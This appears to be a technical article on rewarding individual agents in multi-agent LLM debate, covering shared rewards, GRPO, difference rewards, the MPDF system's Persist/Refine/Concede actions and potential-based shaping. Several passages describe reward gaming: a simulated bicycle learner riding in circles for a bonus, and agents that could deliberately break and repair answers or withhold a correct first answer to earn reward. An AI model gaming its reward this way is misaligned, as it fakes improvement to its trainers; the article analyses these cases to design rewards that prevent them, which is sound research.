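# Rewarding each agent in multi-agent LLM deliberation: own improvement and effect on the group decision

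## Deliberating agents and the problem of a shared reward

In multi-agent deliberation, several large language models (LLMs), or several copies of one model, answer a question together. Each model or copy acts as an agent. It writes an answer, reads what the other agents wrote, revises over one or more rounds, and ends with a final answer that counts as its vote. The answer with the most votes is the group decision. Developers can use ready-made models without further training, or they can train the agents to deliberate better, usually by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers who train the agents have to decide what score each one gets, because several agents contributed to a single decision.

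### One deliberation, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that much later work follows. In one example run from the paper, three agents received a multiple-choice problem about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, the eight products add up to 1001, and the agents must find the sum of the six face numbers. The sum of the eight products factors into (a+b)(c+d)(e+f), where each bracket holds a pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13 and no bracket can equal 1, the brackets are 7, 11 and 13, and the answer is 31.

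In the first round the agents answered 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote at that point would have ended in a three-way tie. Each agent then received the other two responses, with an instruction to take them into account and answer again. In the second round all three answered 31.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, write the general case with N agents and T rounds of revision. Agent i first writes a response from the question alone. In every later round it writes a new one from the question and the previous round's responses. The group decision is

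$$o_T = \mathcal{V}(o_{1,T}, \dots, o_{N,T}),$$

where $o_{i,T}$ is agent i's last response and $\mathcal{V}$ is the majority vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a study of how such discussions go wrong, uses the same voting rule. Du and colleagues called the procedure debate and the name has stuck, but it differs from the adversarial debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for AI safety in 2018, in which two agents argue opposite sides and a judge picks a winner. Deliberating agents share one goal, a correct group decision.

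In the 2023 experiments, three agents that discussed arithmetic problems over two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a plain vote without discussion and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 85.0%, 81.0% and 77.0%, and the error margins of discussion and plain voting overlap. Discussion also requires more model calls than a single vote.

Theory suggests that untrained agents will make only modest gains from deliberation. Liu and colleagues build on a model in which each agent has some degree of belief in every possible answer and increases it whenever a peer gives that answer. Under the model's assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so any gain comes from the vote. That belief rises only if agents also judge the reasoning they read, and judge it better than their existing beliefs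 would lead them to. Counting supporters cannot explain the cube run, where each first-round answer had exactly one. Training aims to make agents judge reasoning reliably.

### From a reward to a training update

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs questions with known answers and a program that checks the model's answers against them. The reward R is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. According to Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, developers of earlier chat models used a second model to score responses by predicting human preferences. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 then showed that rewarding correct final answers could elicit long chains of reasoning.

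The update itself is a policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, written $\pi_\theta$ for a model with parameters θ. If the model answers prompt x with output y and earns R, training changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the output y more likely. Multiplying it by the reward, a score of how good y was, sets how far to move. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bases its whole treatment on this product.

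With rewards of 0 and 1, the rule pushes right answers up and never pushes wrong ones down, and it pushes just as hard on a trivial question as on a difficult one. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b, in the simplest case an average of recent rewards. A baseline reduces noise, and it leaves the expected update unchanged so long as it does not depend on the output under judgement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

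The reason is that the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so an equal push on every output cancels out. The number that remains after the subtraction is the advantage,

$$A = R - b,$$

and it takes the place of R in the update. A positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. ("Group" here means a group of sampled outputs, not a group of agents.) It samples G outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives output i the advantage

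$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose nine out of ten samples are right. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.33 and the wrong one gets −3. Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual method before GRPO, trained a second network of similar size to predict the baseline. GRPO doesn't need that network. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH set of competition problems. Every token in an output receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it mattered. Zhang considers this crude but workable for shorter texts.

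### One reward for every agent

The easiest way to extend this to a group is a shared reward, where every agent gets 1 if the group decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that give every agent the same team reward. It notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding, where an agent is rewarded for the others' work.

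In the cube run, a shared reward would give all three agents a reward of 1. If other attempts at the problem had failed, that reward would become a positive advantage, and training on every message would reinforce the faulty derivations of 18 and 1001 with the same multiplier as the correct derivation of 31.

A shared reward does harm beyond reinforcing bad messages in successful runs. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, vote on a yes-or-no question, and we sample four deliberations. Two of the four group decisions are right, so GRPO assigns +1 to each successful run and −1 to each failed one.

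| Run | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Group decision | Advantage for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | +1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | −1 |

A was right in runs 1 and 3. The update makes its answer in run 1 more likely and its answer in run 3 less likely. It also makes one of A's two wrong answers more likely and the other less likely, so overall it doesn't favor correct answers for A. The same is true for C. For B, the update does favor correct answers, but only because B's votes happened to match the group's in all four runs.

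Over many runs the luck averages out. If B and C are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other and of A, the group succeeds in 84% of the runs where A is right and 36% of those where A is wrong. A learns from that 48-point gap. With eight other agents of the same accuracy instead of two, the gap shrinks to 23 points, but the reward is still either 0 or 1 and about as noisy as before, so A needs roughly four times as many runs to learn this with the same confidence.

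Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyze shared rewards in general. They show that a shared reward moves each agent, on average, in the direction that improves the whole system, but adds noise to each agent's update because the reward also varies with what all the other agents do. Their experiments used grade-school mathematics and a router that picks one agent's answer, with no open discussion. With nine agents, the agents learned faster from a reward that measured each one's contribution than from the shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the two rewards, which fits the arithmetic above, since fewer teammates add less noise to remove.

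*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a shared reward can reinforce redundant or harmful behaviour. This is compatible with the group's updates being correct on average, because any single batch can reinforce a harmful message, and only enough further batches will undo it. A correct average direction for the group also doesn't guarantee that each agent improves. If the others ignore an agent's messages and its vote never changes the result, its expected update is zero, so the reward doesn't train it to become useful.

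Li and colleagues work with a sequential pair, in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to give the answer. In some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, yet a shared reward would still have given both agents the same reward. Training with a shared reward still raised a pair of Qwen3-4B base models from 46.4% to 78.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and per-agent credit reached 79.4%. On AMC23, a much smaller set, per-agent credit scored lower than the shared reward for one model (45.0% against 57.5%) and higher for others. Per-agent credit also used extra computation. In this setting at least, the case for finer credit depends on how much it adds to the gains from a shared reward.

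### The credit assignment problem

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each contributor affected a shared result. For a team of LLM agents, *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding the value of each message, which is the expected reward once the message is in place minus the expected reward just before the agent wrote it. Rewards alone are not enough to determine each agent's effect. Ben-Gal and Tong construct two systems with the same agents and the same distribution of rewards, but one of the agents affects the outcome in only one of the systems. Telling the systems apart requires knowing what each agent did in each run. Work on credit assignment for LLM groups is recent, and there is little of it. Zhang counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models between January 2024 and July 2026, of which four are multi-agent.

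Economists studied this problem much earlier. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. An observer can weigh the cargo they load but cannot tell from the weight how much each man contributed, so each has some reason to work less hard. Their solution was a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever income remains after paying them.

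Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked what pay alone can do when no one observes effort. The central result, which Border (2004) proves in full in lecture notes of the same title, is that no rule for dividing up the whole output can sustain the efficient level of effort. At that level, a worker's last bit of effort costs about as much as it adds to output. If one worker slackens and saves a dollar's worth of effort, output falls by a dollar. To deter this, the worker's pay must fall by at least a dollar. But nobody knows who slackened, so everyone's pay must fall by at least a dollar, which adds up to at least n dollars in a team of n. A rule that always pays out the whole output can cut total pay only by the one dollar of lost output. A scheme that doesn't always pay out everything can solve this by giving each worker a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if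 it falls short.

That bonus scheme looks a lot like a shared reward for a correct group decision, but only half of the economists' problem carries over. Holmstrom's budget constraint does not apply, because a training reward is just a number and the trainer can give the full amount to every agent instead of dividing it. The trainer still faces Alchian and Demsetz's difficulty that individual contributions cannot be inferred from the group's result.

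Dividing the reward anyway can do harm, as Ben-Gal and Tong show with two agents and a router that picks the first one's answer 80% of the time. When both answers are correct, rewarding only the agent whose answer is picked gives the first agent 0.8 on average. But its contribution is zero, because the second agent's answer would have been just as good. Training on this reward teaches agents to compete with one another to be picked.

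Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents on one team reward, had the same problem in games and simulated worlds. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes spurious rewards, which an agent receives because of something a teammate did out of its sight, and the "lazy agent", which stops contributing. In the paper's example, a two-player football team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player shoots better than the other, the weaker player's shots lower the team's score on average, so it learns not to shoot and never gets the practice. One remedy the paper discusses is the difference reward, which measures how much one agent's action changes the whole system's reward.

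### Two questions about each agent

In deliberation, each agent has its own answer and also influences the group. Assigning credit to an agent therefore requires asking both whether its own answer improved and whether it led the group to a better decision.

The cube run shows how the answers can differ. The first two agents went from wrong to right, so their own answers improved. Yet removing either agent's final vote would not change the group's decision of 31. The third agent was right from the start and did not change its answer. Without it, the other two would have had no correct solution to read, only 18 and 1001. They might still have found 31, since Du and colleagues report runs in which every agent starts out wrong and the group ends up right.

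A two-part reward has a local term for the change in the agent's own correctness and a group term for the difference the agent makes to the group's correctness. These terms can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent opens with a wrong but convincing argument, the other two adopt its answer, and the agent corrects itself in the last round. The group then decides wrongly by two votes to one. A reward for self-improvement alone would give this agent full credit, while a shared reward would give zero for both its original mistake and its correction.

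## A two-part reward and the system that introduced it

*Learning to Deliberate* (Yang and Thomason, 2026), first released as a preprint in September 2025, presents the Meta-Policy Deliberation Framework (MPDF), a working system that uses a two-part reward of this kind. The meta-policy decides what to do with an answer and is separate from the language model's policy for writing one.

### Persist, Refine or Concede

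In the protocol of Du and colleagues, every agent writes a new response in every round, however good its current answer is. Yang and Thomason object that a fixed protocol like this gives an agent no way to act on its own uncertainty. In MPDF, each agent chooses in each round whether to Persist (keep its current answer), Refine (rework that answer), or Concede (replace it with a peer's).

A small policy network makes the choice. It takes in the agent's current answer and reasoning, the agent's confidence in them, and the answers of the agent's peers, and outputs a probability for each of the three actions. The policy is decentralized, so each agent chooses an action based on its own observation, without a central controller.

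In the cube problem from the previous section, where the agents opened with 18, 1001 and 31, the agent with 31 should Persist. The other two should Refine or Concede to the agent with 31, since conceding to each other would only replace one wrong answer with another. The agents aren't told which answer is correct, so the network has to learn from whatever clues its input contains.

Training applies the policy gradient to the agent's choice among three actions. A positive advantage makes one of those actions more likely, whereas in training on whole responses it makes hundreds of tokens more likely, so the agent has much less to learn. The agent's possible gains are also limited, because learning when to rework an answer doesn't improve the reworked answer, which depends on the model that writes it.

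### The reward, worked through one round

The local term compares the agent's answer before and after its action:

$$r_i^{\text{local}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct after}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct before}].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that corrects itself earns +1, an agent that abandons a right answer earns −1, and an agent whose answer stays right or stays wrong earns 0. The group term, which Yang and Thomason call the global reward, compares the group decision with and without the agent:

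$$r_i^{\text{global}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{group correct with } i] - \mathbf{1}[\text{group correct without } i].$$

The agent's reward is the plain sum of the two, with no weights:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{local}} + r_i^{\text{global}}.$$

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, deliberate on a yes-or-no question. In one round, A moves from wrong to right, B stays right and C stays wrong, so the group decides correctly by two votes to one. To see how the group would decide without A, we drop A's vote and recount, which leaves B and C tied. If a coin flip settles ties, the pair is right half the time.

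| Agent | Before → after | Local term | Group with agent | Group without agent | Group term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong → right | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | right → right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | wrong → wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A shared reward would have given each agent 1. The two-part reward gives A the most because A improved and its vote was needed. B changed nothing, but the group term still rewards it for holding the right answer in a close vote. C was wrong but gets zero rather than a penalty because the group still decided correctly.

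The main text of *Learning to Deliberate* doesn't specify how to break ties or whether the remaining agents redo the discussion, so the example assumes a coin flip for ties and a recount of the votes without a new discussion.

 

A different tie rule would change the rewards. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) broke ties alphabetically in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, which studied panels of three copies of one model on multiple-choice questions. Under that rule, the group terms of A and B would be 0 or 1, depending on whether the right option comes alphabetically before C's wrong one. In the part of their data with open traces, the tie rule settled 321 of 3,240 votes (about one in ten). Ties are more common in the "without" vote, because removing one of three agents leaves two, who tie whenever they disagree.

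The rewards also depend on whether the remaining agents redo the discussion when one is removed. If A corrected itself only because it read B's reasoning, re-running the discussion without B might leave A and C agreeing on the wrong answer, which would raise B's group term from 0.5 to 1. The difference is larger for an agent that misleads its peers and then corrects itself in the last round. Dropping only its final vote leaves two wrong votes, so its group term is 0 and its reward for that round is 1. If its peers would have reached the right answer without it, a re-run gives a group term of −1 and a reward of 0.

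Even without weights, the local term is stronger than the group term. With three agents, if the group term is measured by deleting an agent's vote and ties are broken by coin flip, it stays between -0.5 and 0.5, while the local term can reach 1. The group term is also zero whenever the other two agents agree. An agent in a group of this size therefore learns mostly from changes in its own answer.

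### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and Thomason tested groups of three agents over three rounds, using small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The six benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, AIME and AMC (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They trained the models first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and then with reinforcement learning on the two-part reward. The results below are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three random seeds.

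| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | AMC | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.90 | 72.71 | 66.91 | 3.33 | 8.43 | 57.83 | 48.17 |
| Vote over independent samples | 49.09 | 80.21 | 73.09 | 4.44 | 12.05 | 68.64 | 56.10 |
| Standard debate | 51.99 | 83.47 | 78.91 | 5.56 | 18.07 | 67.41 | 58.54 |
| MPDF, supervised only | 52.09 | 83.55 | 79.27 | 5.56 | 16.87 | 68.73 | 58.54 |
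| MPDF with PPO | 50.85 | 82.79 | 79.82 | 4.44 | 13.25 | 68.15 | 56.62 |
| MPDF with GRPO | 54.40 | 85.52 | 81.45 | 7.78 | 20.48 | 70.22 | 60.98 |
| MPDF with SoftRankPO | 55.37 | 86.35 | 82.72 | 7.78 | 22.89 | 70.87 | 61.59 |

Supervised training alone brought MPDF level with standard debate. The effect of adding reinforcement learning depended on the update rule. SoftRankPO, Yang and Thomason's own rule, which replaces the size of each reward with its rank, raised the average by 3.3 points over supervised training. GRPO raised it by 2.3 points, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) lowered it.

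The abstract reports a gain of 4–5 points over other multi-agent methods, which is consistent with a comparison against the average of the six multi-agent baselines, 51.2%. MPDF's lead over standard debate, the strongest of the six, is 3.4 points. Part of that lead comes from AIME, which has very few questions but counts for a sixth of the average. All the AIME scores are multiples of one-ninetieth, which fits 30 problems and three seeds, so MPDF's AIME gain over debate amounts to two more right answers in 90 attempts.

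Stronger models had less room to improve. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 80.52% with MPDF, compared with 76.65% for the best competing method. The larger Qwen model already scored 90.90% with a single answer, and MPDF raised it to 94.47%, 0.9 points above standard debate.

MPDF also used fewer tokens than debate. The average number of tokens per question, summed over the six benchmarks, was 47,135 for MPDF and 67,282 for debate, a reduction of 30%. The reduction ranged from 14% on HumanEval to 42% on MATH. Yang and Thomason attribute it to agents revising less often.

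None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the two-part reward. The published text has no experiment that removes the local term or the group term, so the gain could come from either one, from the three-action design, or from reinforcement learning on any sensible reward. A related system gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. *Maestro* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lets several agents propose answers and trains a single central agent to select one. Because only that agent learns, the trainer doesn't have to divide credit among the agents. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same six benchmarks, training the selector raised the average from 51.4% to 54.7%, also a gain of 3.3 points, although the starting point and the method differ.

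The absolute scores of the two systems are not comparable, even though the systems share a first author and most of their set-up. On MATH, MPDF reached 82.72% and Maestro 62.85%, but the plain 8-billion-parameter Llama model also scored higher in the MPDF experiments (66.91%) than in the Maestro experiments (42.85%). On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower in the MPDF experiments (24.72%) than in the Maestro experiments (46.85%). These differences between untrained baselines are large enough to hide the effect of any reward.

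### Why the agents stopped revising

Training changed the agents' behaviour far more than their accuracy. They chose Persist 19.1% of the time after supervised training and 78.8% after reinforcement learning, while the combined share of Refine and Concede fell from 81% to 21%. Yang and Thomason interpret this as calibrated confidence, meaning that the agents learned to recognize good answers and to intervene only when they saw a real improvement to make.

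The local term offers a less flattering explanation. Suppose 80% of an agent's answers start out right, and that refining breaks 5% of right answers and fixes 15% of wrong ones. The expected local term for refining is

$$0.20 \times 0.15 - 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.03 - 0.04 = -0.01.$$

Persisting earns a reward of exactly 0, while revising earns a negative reward on average, so the agent does better by persisting. It can learn this from the average alone, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

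More generally, let p be the share of answers that start right, b the share of right answers that refining breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Refining earns more than persisting if $(1-p)f > pb$, which is the same as

$$p < \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

With the rates above, the break-even point is 75%, so an agent should refine its answers only if its initial accuracy is lower.

In this example, the group term gives the agent no incentive to revise. Under vote deletion with coin-flip ties on a yes-or-no question, an agent whose two peers disagree receives +0.5 for ending right and −0.5 for ending wrong. If refining lowers its chance of ending right by 0.01, its expected reward falls by another 0.01 through the group term. If the peers agree with each other, the group term is zero whatever the agent does. Revision could still be worthwhile if it influences the peers' later answers,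 but a recount of the final votes does not capture that influence.

Real rates vary widely. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured them in groups of ten untrained agents that debated for three rounds. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger, less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard collects difficult subjects from MMLU. The break-even column applies the formula above to the measured rates.

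| Benchmark | Model | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy of a single first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 25.6% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 19.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 24.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 57.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 46.0% |
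| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 53.7% |

On GSM-Hard, revising helps Qwen and Llama but hurts Ministral badly, though a tight limit on response length may explain part of Ministral's 70%. On MMLU-Hard, all three models are within four points of break-even, which is inside the error margins, so the local term gives them almost no incentive to choose between revising and keeping their answers.

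MPDF's benchmarks cover both sides of the break-even point. The larger Qwen model starts at 90.9% on GSM8K, so refining raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at least ten times as often as it breaks right ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model starts at 8.4% on AMC, where refining raises accuracy even if the rate of fixing wrong answers is only a tenth of the rate of breaking right ones. The Persist rate should therefore differ sharply between benchmarks if the agents have learned when to revise. An agent that always knew whether its answer was right would persist as often as it was right, which for the Llama model's first answers means about 73% of the time on GSM8K and 8% on AMC. The overall Persist rate is 78.8%, which is close to the model's first-answer accuracy on GSM8K and far above its 42.9% average across all six benchmarks.

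But persisting alone cannot explain the accuracy gains. If every agent always persisted, the group decision would be a vote over the agents' first answers. A vote over independent samples from the same Llama model averaged 49.09%, while MPDF reached 55.37%, so the revisions agents did make must have improved accuracy. More deliberations included a revision than the overall rate suggests. Three agents acting in three rounds make nine choices, and if each independently has a 78.8% chance of being Persist, only 12% of deliberations would have no revisions.

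Li, Liu and Yuen provide direct evidence that a group can lose accuracy by never revising its answer. They took 6,525 debates among open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and computed what would have happened if each group had kept its initial majority answer. This would have prevented 251 cases in which debate turned a correct majority into a wrong one, but it would also have undone 804 cases in which debate corrected a wrong majority, so accuracy would have fallen by 8.5 points. Their models had no training in when to revise, so a policy that stopped the harmful revisions and kept the helpful ones would have done better than both the original debates and always keeping the initial majority.

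The Persist rate alone cannot show whether MPDF learned such a policy. In the earlier example, 80% of answers are right, and refining has a 5% chance of breaking a right answer and a 15% chance of fixing a wrong one. Two agents in that example could both persist 78.8% of the time and otherwise refine. An agent that chooses when to refine at random loses about 0.002 per round on the local term, and 43% of its changes in correctness are corrections. An agent that refines half of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones gains about 0.009 per round, and 73% of its changes are corrections. The share of changes that are corrections would therefore distinguish calibrated confidence from a general habit of leaving answers alone.

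*Debate Only When Necessary* reports that share for a system that acts on confidence by design.

In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), agents debate only if the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold, and they see their peers' confidence scores along with the responses. With Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, 87% of the changed answers were corrections. Under standard debate, about as many answers changed for the worse as for the better. The selective revision Yang and Thomason describe is therefore possible, at least for a model much larger than theirs and with a threshold set by hand.

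Smaller models may not judge their own accuracy well enough to do the same. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked their agents to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. After three rounds of debate on MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B agents stated 85% on average and were right 44% of the time. Their confidence was only 1.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B agents on GSM-Hard stated 98% and were right 56% of the time, and their confidence was 2.4 points higher for right answers. A policy network that relied on stated confidence would have had very little information about which answers were right, although training could teach it to use a small gap more effectively.

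An agent could also do well without any self-knowledge by watching for disagreement. Li, Liu and Yuen compared ways to predict which correct majorities a debate would overturn. Disagreement among the first answers scored 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a measure of how readily the model changed its answer under pressure scored 0.707. An agent that kept its answer when its peers agreed and reconsidered when they disagreed would look confident and selective. But it would be relying on their votes, and it would keep a wrong answer whenever the whole group shared the mistake.

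Yang and Thomason also credit the shift to a reward that "penalizes redundant edits". The formula contains no such penalty. An agent that rewrites a right answer and ends with the same right answer earns a local term of 0, the same as if it had persisted, and its group term is also the same if the other votes do not change. The reward discourages refining only because a revision might turn a right answer into a wrong one. To discourage edits that leave the answer unchanged, a trainer would have to add an explicit penalty for tokens or revisions.

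## Choosing the local term: paying for an agent's own improvement

An MPDF agent earns a local reward in every round, and over a whole discussion these rewards add up to something simple. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the agent's answer is right after round t and 0 if it is wrong, with $c_0$ for the first, independent answer. Over T rounds the agent earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - c_{t-1}) = c_T - c_0.$$

When an agent's rewards are summed over all rounds, the intermediate values cancel because the value after each round is the value before the next. The total is +1 for an agent that starts wrong and finishes right, −1 for one that starts right and finishes wrong, and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that abandons a right answer in round one and recovers it in round three receives −1 and then +1, for a total of 0.

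This cancellation guards against a familiar mistake in reward design. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal received a bonus for every step it stayed balanced, and learned to ride in circles. A local term that rewarded repairs but ignored breakages would have the same flaw, because an agent could earn reward by repeatedly going wrong on purpose and correcting itself. Subtracting 1 for each breakage removes this gain.

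Discounting partly restores the reward for switching back and forth. Many trainers multiply rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each round of delay, so an agent that goes from wrong to right and back to wrong earns a total of 1 − γ even though it has not improved. To prevent this, a trainer can turn discounting off, which is reasonable for a three-round discussion, or set each round's reward to $\gamma c_t - c_{t-1}$, which makes the discounted total $\gamma^T c_T - c_0$.

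### A second objective

That last formula is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyzed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the learner moves from s to s′. The bonus can speed up learning, and it never changes which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The local term has this form if Φ(s) is the correctness of the agent's current answer.

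Deliberation fails a condition of the guarantee, however. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens in tasks that end after N steps, where the bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential is harmless because no action affects it. The final potential depends on what the learner did, so it can change which ending is best. In one of Grześ's examples, the first ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the learner compares 1,000 with 110 and prefers the first ending. Giving every ending the same potential, normally zero, prevents this.

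In a deliberation, setting the final potential to zero would mean subtracting 1 from the reward of every agent that ends with a right answer. Each agent's local rewards would then sum to −$c_0$, which no revision can change, so the local term would only help the agent learn faster. MPDF's formula doesn't subtract this 1, so each agent has its own final correctness as a second objective alongside the group's.

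The two objectives usually agree, but the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Grześ also gives a two-agent example, a short game whose endings are worth +10, +9 and −10. In the original game the agents never settle on −10, because one agent can always do better by changing its first move. Giving that ending a large enough final potential makes it a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

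Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with the difference reward, the ancestor of the group term, long before anyone trained deliberating language models. One of their two methods gives agent i

$$r_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where G(z) is the system's performance and $G(z_{-i})$ its performance without agent i. With the agent's own correctness as Φ, and no discounting, this is the two-part reward, except that Devlin and colleagues set the final potential to zero. They do so by moving every agent to a dummy end state after each episode, so their shaping leaves the equilibria of the difference reward intact. Their other method adds shaping to the shared reward and uses $G(z_{-i})$ itself as the potential, which requires no knowledge of the task.

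They tested both in toy worlds. In the first, 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, and they reached stable behaviour 23.8 times faster with the combined reward than with the difference reward alone. In the second, four agents searched a large grid for points of interest, and the combined reward improved their final performance by 196%. The benefit depended on the potential, and a potential that drew agents towards overcrowded sections of the beach lowered the final result.

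Rewarding agents only for their own success worked badly on the beach, where agents interfered with one another, but worked better than difference rewards on the large grid, where they rarely did. Deliberation looks more like the grid, since one agent's correct answer doesn't make another's less correct. This supports including a local term, though the evidence comes from small environments without language models.

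### Change in correctness, final correctness and the first answer

A trainer could drop the subtraction and give each agent a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. For revisions, this would not change the expected update. An agent's local rewards from round $t$ onwards add up to $c_T - c_{t-1}$, and nothing the agent does in round $t$ can affect $c_{t-1}$, so $c_{t-1}$ is a baseline. Subtracting it does reduce noise when most answers stay the same, because most agents then earn 0 instead of a mixture of 0s and 1s.

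The first answer is different because the agent's own output determines $c_0$. If a trainer applies the change rule to the whole discussion, an agent that starts wrong and finishes right earns 1, while one that is right throughout earns 0. The agent could learn to withhold a correct answer until the second round. MPDF avoids this because its policy network acts only after the first answer exists. A trainer who updates the language model itself has to leave the first answer out of the update or reward it separately for correctness.

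Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, left it out of their main experiment. They trained small models to discuss, starting from the second turn, using rewards from a separate verifier model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Without discussion, the two trained versions of Phi-3 (3.4 billion parameters) scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% before training. But after three turns of discussion, three agents trained only on a logical inference dataset reached 72.0% on GSM8K, compared with 64.0% for untrained agents.

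Liu and colleagues rewarded both first and revised responses. For each question, their method samples eight first responses, puts two of them into a new prompt, and samples up to eight revised responses. Each response earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table compares Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way with the same model trained on first responses only. The figures are average percentages over four sets of competition mathematics problems, and the discussions had five agents and one round of revision.

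| Trained on | Single response | Vote over first responses | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses only | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| First and revised responses | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion went from lowering scores by 0.6 points to raising them by 4.9. First responses also improved, so practice at revising seems to carry over to solving problems alone. Some of the gain may come from more practice, since the model trained on up to twice as many responses per question. A model with 3 billion parameters gained less, rising from 33.6% to 35.8% after discussion.

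### What repairs, breakages and right answers should earn

MPDF's local term sets the same price for a repair and a breakage. Suppose instead that a repair earns u and a breakage costs v. With initial accuracy p, fix rate f and break rate b as before, refining now earns more than persisting if

$$p < \frac{fu}{fu + bv}.$$

In the earlier example, doubling the penalty for breakages lowers the break-even accuracy from 75% to 60%, and doubling the reward for repairs raises it to 86%. Under the doubled penalty, an agent with an accuracy of 70% would avoid revisions that make it more accurate on average. The reward and penalty should therefore be equal in size if the aim is the agent's own accuracy. A trainer might still penalize breakages more in early rounds, when peers will read the wrong answer and may adopt it.

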